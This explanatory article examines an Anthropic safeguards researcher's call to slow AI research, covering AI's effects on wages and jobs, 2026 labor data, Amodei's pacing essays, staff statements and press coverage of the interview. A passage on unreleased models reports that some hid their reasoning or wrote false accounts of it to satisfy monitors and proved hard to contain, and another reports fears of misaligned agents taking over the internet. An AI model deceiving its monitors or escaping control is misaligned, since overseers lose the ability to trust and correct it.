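A blogger at GOLIKEHELLMACHINE, who has spent more than twenty years in training and operations, accuses Lin of confusing jobs with work. Automation did close the typing pools, the blogger argues, but exterminators still have work despite better mousetraps. The blogger traces the labor behind four framed maps on a wall, from the designer to the thousands of people involved in making the printer, and complains that Lin doesn't seem to see people like the cleaners and elevator technicians at Anthropic's own office. The blogger's workplace displays things people have flushed down the toilet, including bricks, and the blogger expects that humans will have to deal with them for the foreseeable future.

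The distinction between jobs and work doesn't refute Lin, because his prediction is about who gets paid. If a robot cleans the office, the work continues but the cleaner is unemployed. Exterminators kept their jobs when mousetraps improved because customers still needed someone to find the nest and set the traps, but a capable enough robot could do that too.

The point about physical work is more serious. It's unfair to say that cleaners don't exist for Lin, since physical work is his reason for expecting a delay. But he only described what would have to happen before robots replaced cleaners, and the published accounts of the interview include no evidence from him that this will happen. The blogger thinks robots that can clean a home are a very long way off, after five decades of unmet expectations. Superhuman AI could remove one cause of the past delays, the lack of software that can control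 a robot in an unfamiliar place, but it wouldn't automatically provide cheap robot hands that survive years of use in a sewer.

People also value some work because a person does it. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives entertainment, professional sports and companionship as examples. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, but people still pay to watch humans play. The post doesn't claim this guarantees enough jobs, though. People still keep horses for pleasure, but there are far fewer horses than before the car.

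### When AI is better but not cheaper

Whether someone keeps a job depends on cost as well as ability. Werdmuller points out that AI can take a person's job without being better at it, as long as it is good enough and cheap enough for an employer to profit from the change. He says the newspaper company McClatchy had just made that choice in its newsrooms. AI may also be the wrong choice for a job it does better than a person, because the same computing power would earn more elsewhere.

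Economists explain this with comparative advantage, which means giving up less to do something than others would. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* gives the example of a radiologist who talks to patients and judges what to do about the results while AI reads the scans. The radiologist keeps those tasks because the computing power needed for them could instead be used to diagnose thousands of other scans.

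In a hypothetical example, an AI server can read 100 scans or hold 20 consultations in an hour, while a doctor can read 5 scans or hold 4 consultations. The server is faster at both, but it gives up 5 scans for each consultation, while the doctor gives up only 1.25. If servers are so scarce that an hour on one costs $100, an AI consultation costs $5. A doctor who charges slightly less than that can still earn almost $20 an hour.

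As companies build more servers, an hour on one becomes cheaper, and the doctor has to charge less:

doctor's hourly pay ≤ (4 / 20) × price of a server-hour

If food and shelter cost the doctor the equivalent of $3 for each hour worked, that is the subsistence wage.

| Price of a server-hour | Cost of an AI consultation | Most the doctor can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $5.00 | $20 |
| $50 | $2.50 | $10 |
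| $15 | $0.75 | $3 |
| $10 | $0.50 | $2 |

Below $15 the doctor still has a comparative advantage in consultations and could find patients, but couldn't live on the pay. Faster AI can have the same effect as cheaper AI. If the server could hold 200 consultations an hour and still cost $100, the doctor could earn at most $2.

In a country with a minimum wage, the doctor would lose the job earlier. At the US federal minimum of $7.25 an hour, a clinic would have no reason to hire the doctor once a server-hour cost less than about $36. Lin's word "unemployable" probably makes the most sense if it means that nobody would pay enough for a person's work, even though there may always be something useful that person could do.

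The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that people might keep good jobs however capable AI becomes. His main condition is a limit on the supply of AI that doesn't also limit people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use. In the example, such limits would keep the price of a server-hour high. That condition is hard to meet while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers. Without restrictions, AI companies could also bid up the price of the energy and land people need until $3 an hour was no longer enough to live on.

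*AGI will not make labor worthless*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives more reasons for optimism. Engines could replace horses almost completely, but people and AI differ more than horses and engines did. People can use new technology to become more productive, which horses couldn't. People also own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The post concedes that this isn't a mathematical deduction, and that comparative advantage alone doesn't ensure that people earn enough to eat. Who owns the AI matters a great deal, because a few very rich owners can employ only so many musicians and gardeners.

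In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling too low to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. That isn't quite the same as nobody having a job. If Lin means the next few decades, he is more confident than Barnett, since few people would call a one in three chance "very likely".

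### What labor data from 2026 show

The United States has about 1.5 million, or 4.5%, fewer white-collar jobs than it would if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019, according to a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the group RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass and RAISE US report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs. AI may be a cause, but so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

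The economist Barış Kaymak found a similar pattern in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations where AI can do more of the tasks, especially among young people. The paper shows that workers in these occupations aren't leaving or losing jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. So far, the data don't look much like the first step in Lin's sequence, in which people lose the jobs they have.

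New graduates may already be going through something like the second step, changing occupation before they have properly started their first. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the graduates most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

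*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), however, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when the analysis included people who said they wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a decline confined to the most exposed graduates could be hard to see in a figure for all of them.

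Unemployed people have become less likely to find work since mid-2023. Workers less exposed to AI accounted for about half of that decline, so *Aggregate or Structural?* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) concluded that exposure to AI was important but not dominant. Even Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he didn't see a significant impact of AI on the US labor market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

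The official measure closest to Lin's "permanently" is long-term unemployment, which means looking for work for six months or more. Its rate has been stable since August 2025, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026), but the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of the unemployed in most age and education groups than before the pandemic. Six months without work is very different from never working again, and the measure excludes people who have given up looking.

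Lin expects the end of work to follow from AI that doesn't exist yet, so he would also predict a fairly normal labor market in 2026. Wilkins treats the thin evidence of job losses as a reason to doubt Lin, but it is consistent with Lin's prediction. Even proof that AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs wouldn't show that people will run out of other occupations. If AI became as capable as Lin expects, the data could start to count for or against him by showing whether displaced workers found lasting work elsewhere.

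### Slower research or income support

Lin's reported reasons for a slowdown are about safety testing and control, not jobs. His prediction about jobs is a weaker reason, because slower research would postpone the end of paid work without preventing it. The main benefit would be more time for governments to prepare. Physical workers might not gain even that time, because a limited supply of robots may delay their replacement for longer than any slowdown in AI would.

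Some kinds of slowdown could make things worse for office workers at first. The cap on research computing power that Larsen and Dean propose would leave much more computing power for customers. In the doctor example, that is like putting many more servers on the market, which lowers the price of a server-hour and the doctor's pay. AI would improve more slowly, but companies could use more of today's AI to replace people.

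A government worried mainly about jobs would do better to influence how quickly employers adopt AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes this approach. The company published it with a framework of June 2026 that recommends different measures for three levels of US unemployment:

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, and investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies |
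| About 10% | Expanded unemployment insurance, and incentives for companies to displace workers gradually |
| Unprecedented | New taxes to replace lost income, perhaps through a basic income or a public investment fund |

Lin's prediction belongs in the last row, where Anthropic is least certain of the right response. Anthropic has therefore planned for something like the future he describes, and it considers slowing the rollout of AI at a lower level of unemployment than he expects.

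Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, would put full employment ahead of cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education. If Lin is right, robots could eventually do those jobs too, and governments would have to keep paying people for work that machines could do more cheaply. Voters might still prefer that to a basic income. Creating these jobs would also be useful during the years when people can still find a second occupation and Lin's sequence could still turn out to be wrong.

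Either policy could be funded even if wages collapsed. Anthropic (2026) cites an economic model in which output doubles while wages collapse, so there would be more to share but fewer people would be paid any of it. Income support would also keep people spending. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 don't consider whether anyone could afford to buy the extra output.

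Lin, however, was talking about everyone on Earth, and most countries have no frontier AI company to tax. Their governments would lose tax revenue from wages just as their citizens began to need support. A slowdown would give these governments longer to prepare, but they would still need a share of the profits that companies in the United States and China make from AI. Anthropic's framework covers only the United States.

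## Calls for a slower pace from other staff and from Anthropic's chief executive

When Palisade published Lin's interview, Anthropic's chief executive had already been calling for slower AI development for two months, and hundreds of employees had signed a statement asking the US government to help make it possible. Lin was unusual mainly because he gave a figure for the slowdown, one that goes well beyond anything Anthropic has offered to do.

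### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He gave two reasons for asking then. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mostly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, he saw the attack on Hugging Face as a warning to every company. He thought that more capable agents that were just as badly aligned could have done catastrophic damage, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

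Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause. Models were too weak then to deceive or hack to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compares studying those models to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

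The essay proposes three steps, which companies and governments don't have to take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
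3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and asked governments to require it of other companies. Vonk pointed out on the day the essay appeared that the other two steps are requests to everyone else. By mid-October, six METR employees had this kind of access at Anthropic, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026). Embedded evaluators don't slow development themselves, but if a company promises to go slower, they can check whether it is keeping that promise.

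In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably. Karpf himself was less impressed. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares.

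### The employees' statement

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from a statement that employees of frontier companies published on 28 July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

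The statement had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei signed it, as did several of Anthropic's other co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count from the first evening:

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
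| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The percentages are approximate because the staff totals come from LinkedIn, but Anthropic employees were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI employees. Both companies endorsed the statement. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, had already called for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI in June, Quartz (2026) reported. Scientific American added that the company planned to bring governments and rivals together to work out whether that was feasible.

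The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they don't want a pause but do want the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support them (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Some signers added comments, which differed widely on the need for a slowdown. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

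Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction, accused the signers of understating the danger. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right, since it let people with different views of the danger sign. But it also means the 1,324 signers can't be counted as supporters of what Lin proposed in November. Some would probably agree with him, while others signed only because they wanted a plan to exist.

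### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

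His argument is narrower than those words suggest. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake. He wrote that researchers see the danger clearly but continue because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies shouldn't decide on their own to build such systems.

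The day after his announcement, Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he was afraid it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said. He also thought people at the companies could be too paranoid about OpenAI or China, and that this helped them justify pushing ahead.

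Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so his account is weak evidence of how the company behaves over time, and he doesn't claim to have seen misconduct. His resignation is better understood as a judgment about incentives, much like Lin's complaint that competition leaves too little time for safety testing.

Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here", and gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in the same post. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Given his position, this admission is more damaging than anything in the published accounts of Lin's interview.

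*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders had issued similar warnings days earlier. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's announcement. Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, so Coxon can't have been the only reason for the essay.

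### Fears about unreleased models

Nine days after Lin's interview, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), based on more than two dozen sources who knew about debates inside the two companies. Mills writes that many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that in internal tests these models had become difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

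Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. People at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Employees who knew what a release could lead to feared that the executives would put profits first.

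An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson said the company had been clear that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs ...", and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply also helps Lin's case for slowing research, because holding back a release does nothing about a danger that begins in training.

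Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story. Anthropic and OpenAI have about 16,000 employees according to LinkedIn, so even if every source worked at one of the two companies, they would be about 0.2% of the staff. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) describes all of the sources as employees, but Mills also spoke to people outside the companies. The sources may be the people who know the models best, or simply the most worried.

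### Whether Lin was dissenting

| Who | Named? | Still at the company? | How large a slowdown | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Yes | Yes | To about a quarter of the current pace | AI companies |
| Amodei | Yes | Yes | Slower, with no target for the overall pace | Companies and governments |
| Signers of the statement | Yes | Yes, when they signed | None yet, only the means to slow down later | The US government, with other countries |
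| Coxon | Yes | No, he left the industry | No figure | Not private companies alone |
| Axios's sources | No | Some are employees, some outsiders | From withholding models to ending new training | Mainly the companies |

The people who wanted companies to stop training new models spoke anonymously. They may have feared for their jobs, but they were also describing unreleased models, which companies keep confidential. Lin discussed the future of AI in general terms and could do so under his own name. His call is notable because he was a current employee who asked for a large cut and gave its size. Gao, also speaking by name, had asked in July for a coordinated slowdown but gave no figure.

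Lin and Amodei both want more time for safety work, and both want companies to keep developing AI during the slowdown, but they differ greatly on how much slower the companies should go. Amodei gave some figures only in his follow-up essay of 30 November. In it, he proposes that a law on frontier AI should require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

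The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days. He had compared the September essay to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. On that scale, Lin would slow to about 22 km/h, which Häggström would presumably still consider too fast.

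Whether Lin was dissenting depends partly on whom he meant. He addressed AI companies in general, which suggests he wanted them all to cut their research together. That would be a much stronger version of Amodei's second step, and Anthropic could share the goal without changing what it does today. If he instead wanted Anthropic to cut its research whatever its rivals did, he was criticizing his employer's decisions.

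So Lin was probably going further in a direction Anthropic had already chosen. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain only about four weeks, far less than Lin's cut probably would. An employee can support a company's stated policy and still think the company is doing far too little to carry it out. Lin's position isn't extreme outside the company, where Lifland, for example, would pause AI research as soon as possible.

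### Staying or leaving

If Lin thinks AI companies should do a quarter of the research they do now, it is fair to ask why he works for one. Amodei's reason for Anthropic to exist offers a general answer. He argues that several companies can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they build it. In his view, a careful company can make its own models safer and put pressure on the others by setting an example.

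Safety researchers have more specific reasons to stay. They can study the most capable models before release and argue with the people who decide how to train them. Their warnings also carry more weight while they work at the company. The employees' statement drew attention because the signers were building the technology, and a similar statement by former employees would probably have mattered less. Hubinger evidently finds these reasons good enough, since he agreed with Coxon and kept his job.

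The main argument against this is that Anthropic adds to the speed it criticizes. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence on the others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is pushing its rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety practices. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company could set a good example from second place, though with less influence.

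On 18 November, three days after Lin's interview, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized a statement making a similar charge. It declared that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's dropped commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web. By 24 November the organizers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the center's *AISN #86* (November 2026).

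Some of the signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. They and the safety researchers can agree that Anthropic's warnings don't match its conduct, but they would presumably disagree about whether the warnings or the conduct should change. The statement therefore isn't good evidence of support for a slowdown. It does challenge one reason for working at Anthropic, the belief that a race is less dangerous if Anthropic leads it. But someone could agree with the whole statement and still stay, because an unsafe company needs safety researchers more than a safe one does.

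Safety work can also help a company go faster. The safeguards Lin works on allow Anthropic to sell models it might otherwise have to hold back, and the income pays for more research. Safeguards are still worth having because they prevent real harm, but a researcher who wants less research has to count the added research as a drawback.

Much then depends on what would happen if the researcher left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher removes 10 units of risk a year and adds 3 by helping the company grow. If nobody replaces them, leaving raises the risk by 7 units. If a replacement would remove 8 and also add 3, leaving raises it by only 2, and taking a job elsewhere that removed 4 would be better than staying. People who think good safety researchers are hard to replace will tend to stay. By the same calculation, someone who mainly makes models more capable can have a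 reason to leave, because a company that struggles to replace them will slow down a little.

Coxon worked on pretraining and Lin works on safeguards, so even if they held the same view of Anthropic, it could be right for Coxon to leave and for Lin to stay. Coxon's criticism of the reasoning that keeps people at the company is harder for Lin to answer, because the expectation that rivals will race can be self-fulfilling. One way to stay without simply accepting that reasoning is to call publicly for the whole industry to slow down, as Lin did.

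### What protects or deters staff who speak

Money is the most obvious deterrent. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, so he gave them all up. He still holds equity in OpenAI. Mills notes that most researchers who resign over safety have worked longer and presumably keep their shares, but they lose what they would have earned by staying. In 2024 OpenAI stopped asking departing employees to promise not to criticize it or risk losing equity they had already earned.

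The share sale created another pressure. After Coxon and Hubinger spoke out in September, The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning could complicate the offering. US securities law also limits what a company and its representatives can say while it is selling shares, so companies usually tell their staff to be careful. Lin spoke in the last days before the sale, when a company would normally be most anxious about publicity. But investors don't necessarily dislike a slower pace. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the waiting period, although one morning's trading is weak evidence and 14 days is a small concession.

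The law protects reports to the authorities better than interviews. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing employees responsible for addressing serious safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger to the government or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Lin's work might qualify him for the protection against punishment, but a video interview isn't that kind of report. California also forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, and this rule might cover public arguments for slowing down an industry.

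Lin's best protection was probably that Anthropic's chief executive had already written that "we must slow the pace". Hubinger had said harsher things in September, and Axios still called him Anthropic's alignment lead in late November. This protection covers only opinions the company can tolerate. It would be much weaker for an employee who revealed test results or accused a named executive of hiding a danger, and such people are more likely to ask for anonymity, as Mills's sources did.

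Anthropic doesn't appear to have responded to Lin in public. Its reply to Axios comes closest because it addressed the same question, whether the company would slow down to its own disadvantage, but it was responding to other people's fears. The company hadn't immediately responded to the Associated Press about Coxon either. Silence is easiest for Anthropic because if it endorsed Lin's figure, people would ask why it wasn't already cutting its research, and if it rejected the figure, it would have to say how much slower it thinks AI companies should go.

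## How commentators treated the interview

Critics of the interview discussed Lin's motives more than his proposal. They pointed out that he works for Anthropic and that the video came out just before the company's share sale, and concluded that he was helping to sell the shares. They generally left out that he had also asked AI companies to do much less research, which would be an unusual request from someone promoting a share sale.

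### What each article emphasized

Wilkins links the forecast to the share sale from the start. In the full headline of his Futurism article, humans become unemployable "After Its IPO" (Anthropic's initial public offering), although Lin doesn't mention the sale in any of the quotations. Wilkins opens by asking whether readers would unleash a technology that destroys their way of life in order to get rich, and writes that Lin evidently would. He names Lin's job in safeguards without explaining it, and focuses instead on the fact that Anthropic pays people like Lin partly in shares.

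Free Press Journal put the proposed slowdown in its headline, gave it a section of its own, and ended with a neutral account of Lin's career. But it never mentioned the share sale, so its readers didn't learn about Lin's possible financial interest.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) treats Lin's job at Anthropic as a credential. The subheading calls Lin an "insider" who raised the alarm about jobs days before the market debut. The headline, subheading and summary are all about work and welfare and do not mention slowing down.

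IT Home's article, carried by 凤凰网, leads with the forecast for the end of 2027. It lists Lin's three areas of safety work but leaves out the proposal and the share sale. It adds Anthropic's research finding that 68% of observed Claude use involves tasks AI could in theory do alone, and warns that this doesn't necessarily mean AI will replace the jobs.

Werdmuller starts from Lin's remark that AI will soon be able to "defeat you, personally". He finds this a one-dimensional view of humanity that reduces people to how much they produce. He expects AI to change work as spreadsheets did, removing some jobs and creating others, and he doesn't think it can write a poem that speaks to the heart. At the end he turns to motive and calls the warning a good way to make an AI company's product look more powerful and valuable. Since he was responding to Futurism's account, he may not have known that Lin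 had proposed a slowdown.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Carlo Versano, Newsweek's director of politics and culture, wrote in a newsletter that Anthropic is one of the most dangerous companies ever to go public, and cited Lin as an employee who says so himself. Versano's quotation from Lin about people relying on welfare is worded differently from Wilkins's, so he probably found it elsewhere, perhaps in a post on X.

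| Article | Led with | Lin's call to slow down | Use of his job | Share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkins | Jobs and the share sale | Not mentioned | A reason for suspicion | Central |
| Free Press Journal | Jobs and the slowdown | In the headline | Neutral background | Not mentioned |
| IBTimes UK | Jobs | Not in the headline, subheading or summary | A credential | In the subheading |
| 凤凰网 | The 2027 forecast | Not mentioned | Neutral background | Not mentioned |
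| Werdmuller | AI "defeating" people | Not mentioned | Little, beyond naming it | In the closing argument |
| Newsweek, as summarized by Newsroom America | The share sale | Not mentioned, though Amodei's is | Evidence from inside the company | Central |

Leaving out the proposal made Lin easier to dismiss. When Coxon resigned two months earlier, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon hadn't told people what to do about the danger. Lin did tell them, and he gave a number, but a reader who saw only the Futurism article would have had the same complaint about him.

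AI safety writers seem to have said little about the interview. They had plenty else to discuss that month, including METR's report and Christiano's interview. They were also already familiar with calls for slower research, while the prediction about jobs surprised journalists.

### The case that Lin was marketing

Wilkins makes the fullest case that Lin had a "vested interest" in frightening people. He says that Lin receives shares from Anthropic, that investors pay more for a company whose AI seems more powerful, and that Lin described a very powerful AI days before the shares went on sale.

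Werdmuller adds that fear can sell the product as well as the shares, because people who think they will fall behind without AI are more likely to use it. Clementine (2026) mocks the timing in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Says Humans Are Doomed, Days Before IPO Pays Him*, published on a small website, The Dingo Daily, writing that the apocalypse "always seems to arrive right before the stock does". The piece uses the same remarks as Wilkins and an image file with almost the same name, so it probably retells the Futurism article and is not a separate judgment.

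The outlets also stood to benefit from fear. Wilkins accuses Lin of scaremongering, but the article's headline declares nearly all humans unemployable.

### Lin's shares

Lin almost certainly owns shares or has a right to them. Wilkins concedes that Anthropic's filing doesn't list individual employees' holdings, so the evidence is indirect. Coxon's first shares would have vested after about six months. If Lin joined on similar terms, his began vesting roughly a year before the interview, though he may have given them away since.

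Any Anthropic shares Lin holds could be worth a lot. On the day trading began, Palazzolo wrote in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* that many employees were about to become millionaires, if not billionaires. That makes it plausible that Lin has a large holding, but it doesn't establish what Lin owns.

Anthropic may also have tried to hire people who care less about this money. Marcus (2026), in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion fantasy*, mentions a report that the company sometimes asked job candidates whether they could accept its stock falling to zero. This is weak evidence about Lin, since candidates could say yes just to get the job.

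### Fear and the share price

It is less certain whether frightening talk raises the price. Investors might infer from a warning that the technology is powerful and will earn a lot of money. They might also infer that governments will restrict it, customers will hesitate, or an accident will ruin the company.

Business journalists expected the warnings to be awkward for the share sale. In September, after Coxon and Hubinger had spoken out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and asked how the company's lawyers would handle it. The lawyers would have had little difficulty if such warnings were known to help sell shares.

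Even if fear does help, one interview with a little-known researcher could hardly have had much effect on a company worth about $1.5 trillion. A 0.01% rise in the share price would add $150 million to the company's value, which is implausibly large for an hour on YouTube, but someone with $5 million in shares would gain only $500.

### Investors and a slower pace

Lin's proposal is the hardest part of the interview to explain as marketing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic's filing makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of these agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company with such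 commitments needs its revenue to keep growing, but Lin was asking it to do only a quarter of the research behind its future products.

Versano saw the same conflict in Amodei's much milder proposals. He asked how a public company could slow down when its shareholders expect growth, and whether pension funds, such as the one for California's teachers, would support a decision that lowered the stock price. He also disagreed with a Wall Street Journal editorial that called regulation the biggest threat to Anthropic. Lin's proposal would probably need regulation to work.

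The earlier example can include this. Let *a* be the rise in the share price from publicity, *q* the increase in the chance of a real slowdown because of the interview, and *d* the share of the company's value that a slowdown would destroy. Lin profits only if

a > q × d

If *a* is 0.01% and a slowdown would halve the price, he loses money once the interview raises the probability of a slowdown by more than 0.02 percentage points.

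Wilkins's best reply is that Lin may have expected the call to have no effect. If nobody is going to cut research to a quarter, calling for it requires no sacrifice and makes the speaker sound responsible. It even advertises the technology, since people rarely ask to slow down something that doesn't work. This is possible, but it makes the charge very hard to test, because critics could call it hype whether a researcher stayed silent about a slowdown or called for one.

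Investors might also welcome a slowdown if every company took part, because Anthropic could then spend less on research and keep selling its existing models without a rival overtaking it. Its shares rose when Amodei announced the 14-day wait, which weakly supports this idea. Investors would be less likely to welcome a cut to a quarter, because they paid for much more growth than existing models could provide.

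### The timing

Wilkins and Werdmuller both stress that the interview came days before the sale. But the public had known for months that a sale was possible. On 1 June, 171 days before trading began, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing. Almost anything its staff said during those months would have come before the sale. A warning after the sale would have looked no better, because the speaker would still have owned shares.

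Four days is a smaller gap than most dates in that period would have left, so some suspicion about the timing is reasonable. But Palisade published the video, and no one has reported that Anthropic or Lin chose the date. Lin's figure of 1.3 years might suggest that the conversation took place some weeks earlier, in which case he may not have known how close the two dates would be.

The order of events also weakens the charge. The share price was known on 18 November. Wilkins and Free Press Journal published on the 19th, and Werdmuller, Clementine, IT Home and IBTimes UK published later, so none of these articles could have affected what the first buyers paid. Only the video and the early clips on X came out before the price was known, and big investment funds don't usually base what they pay for a stock on such clips.

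The articles could still have affected the later trading price, which matters more to employees. But companies usually bar staff from selling for several months after a share sale, often about 180 days. If Anthropic's terms were typical, then for Lin to profit, his warning would have had to keep the price up until the following spring.

The company itself is even less likely to have planned the interview, because the law limits publicity during a share sale. In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share sale, and Google had to add the text to its prospectus. Anthropic's lawyers would have known the danger of using an employee's video to promote the stock. Lin could have acted alone, but the charge would then concern his own shares rather than a marketing strategy.

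### The warnings in Anthropic's share filing

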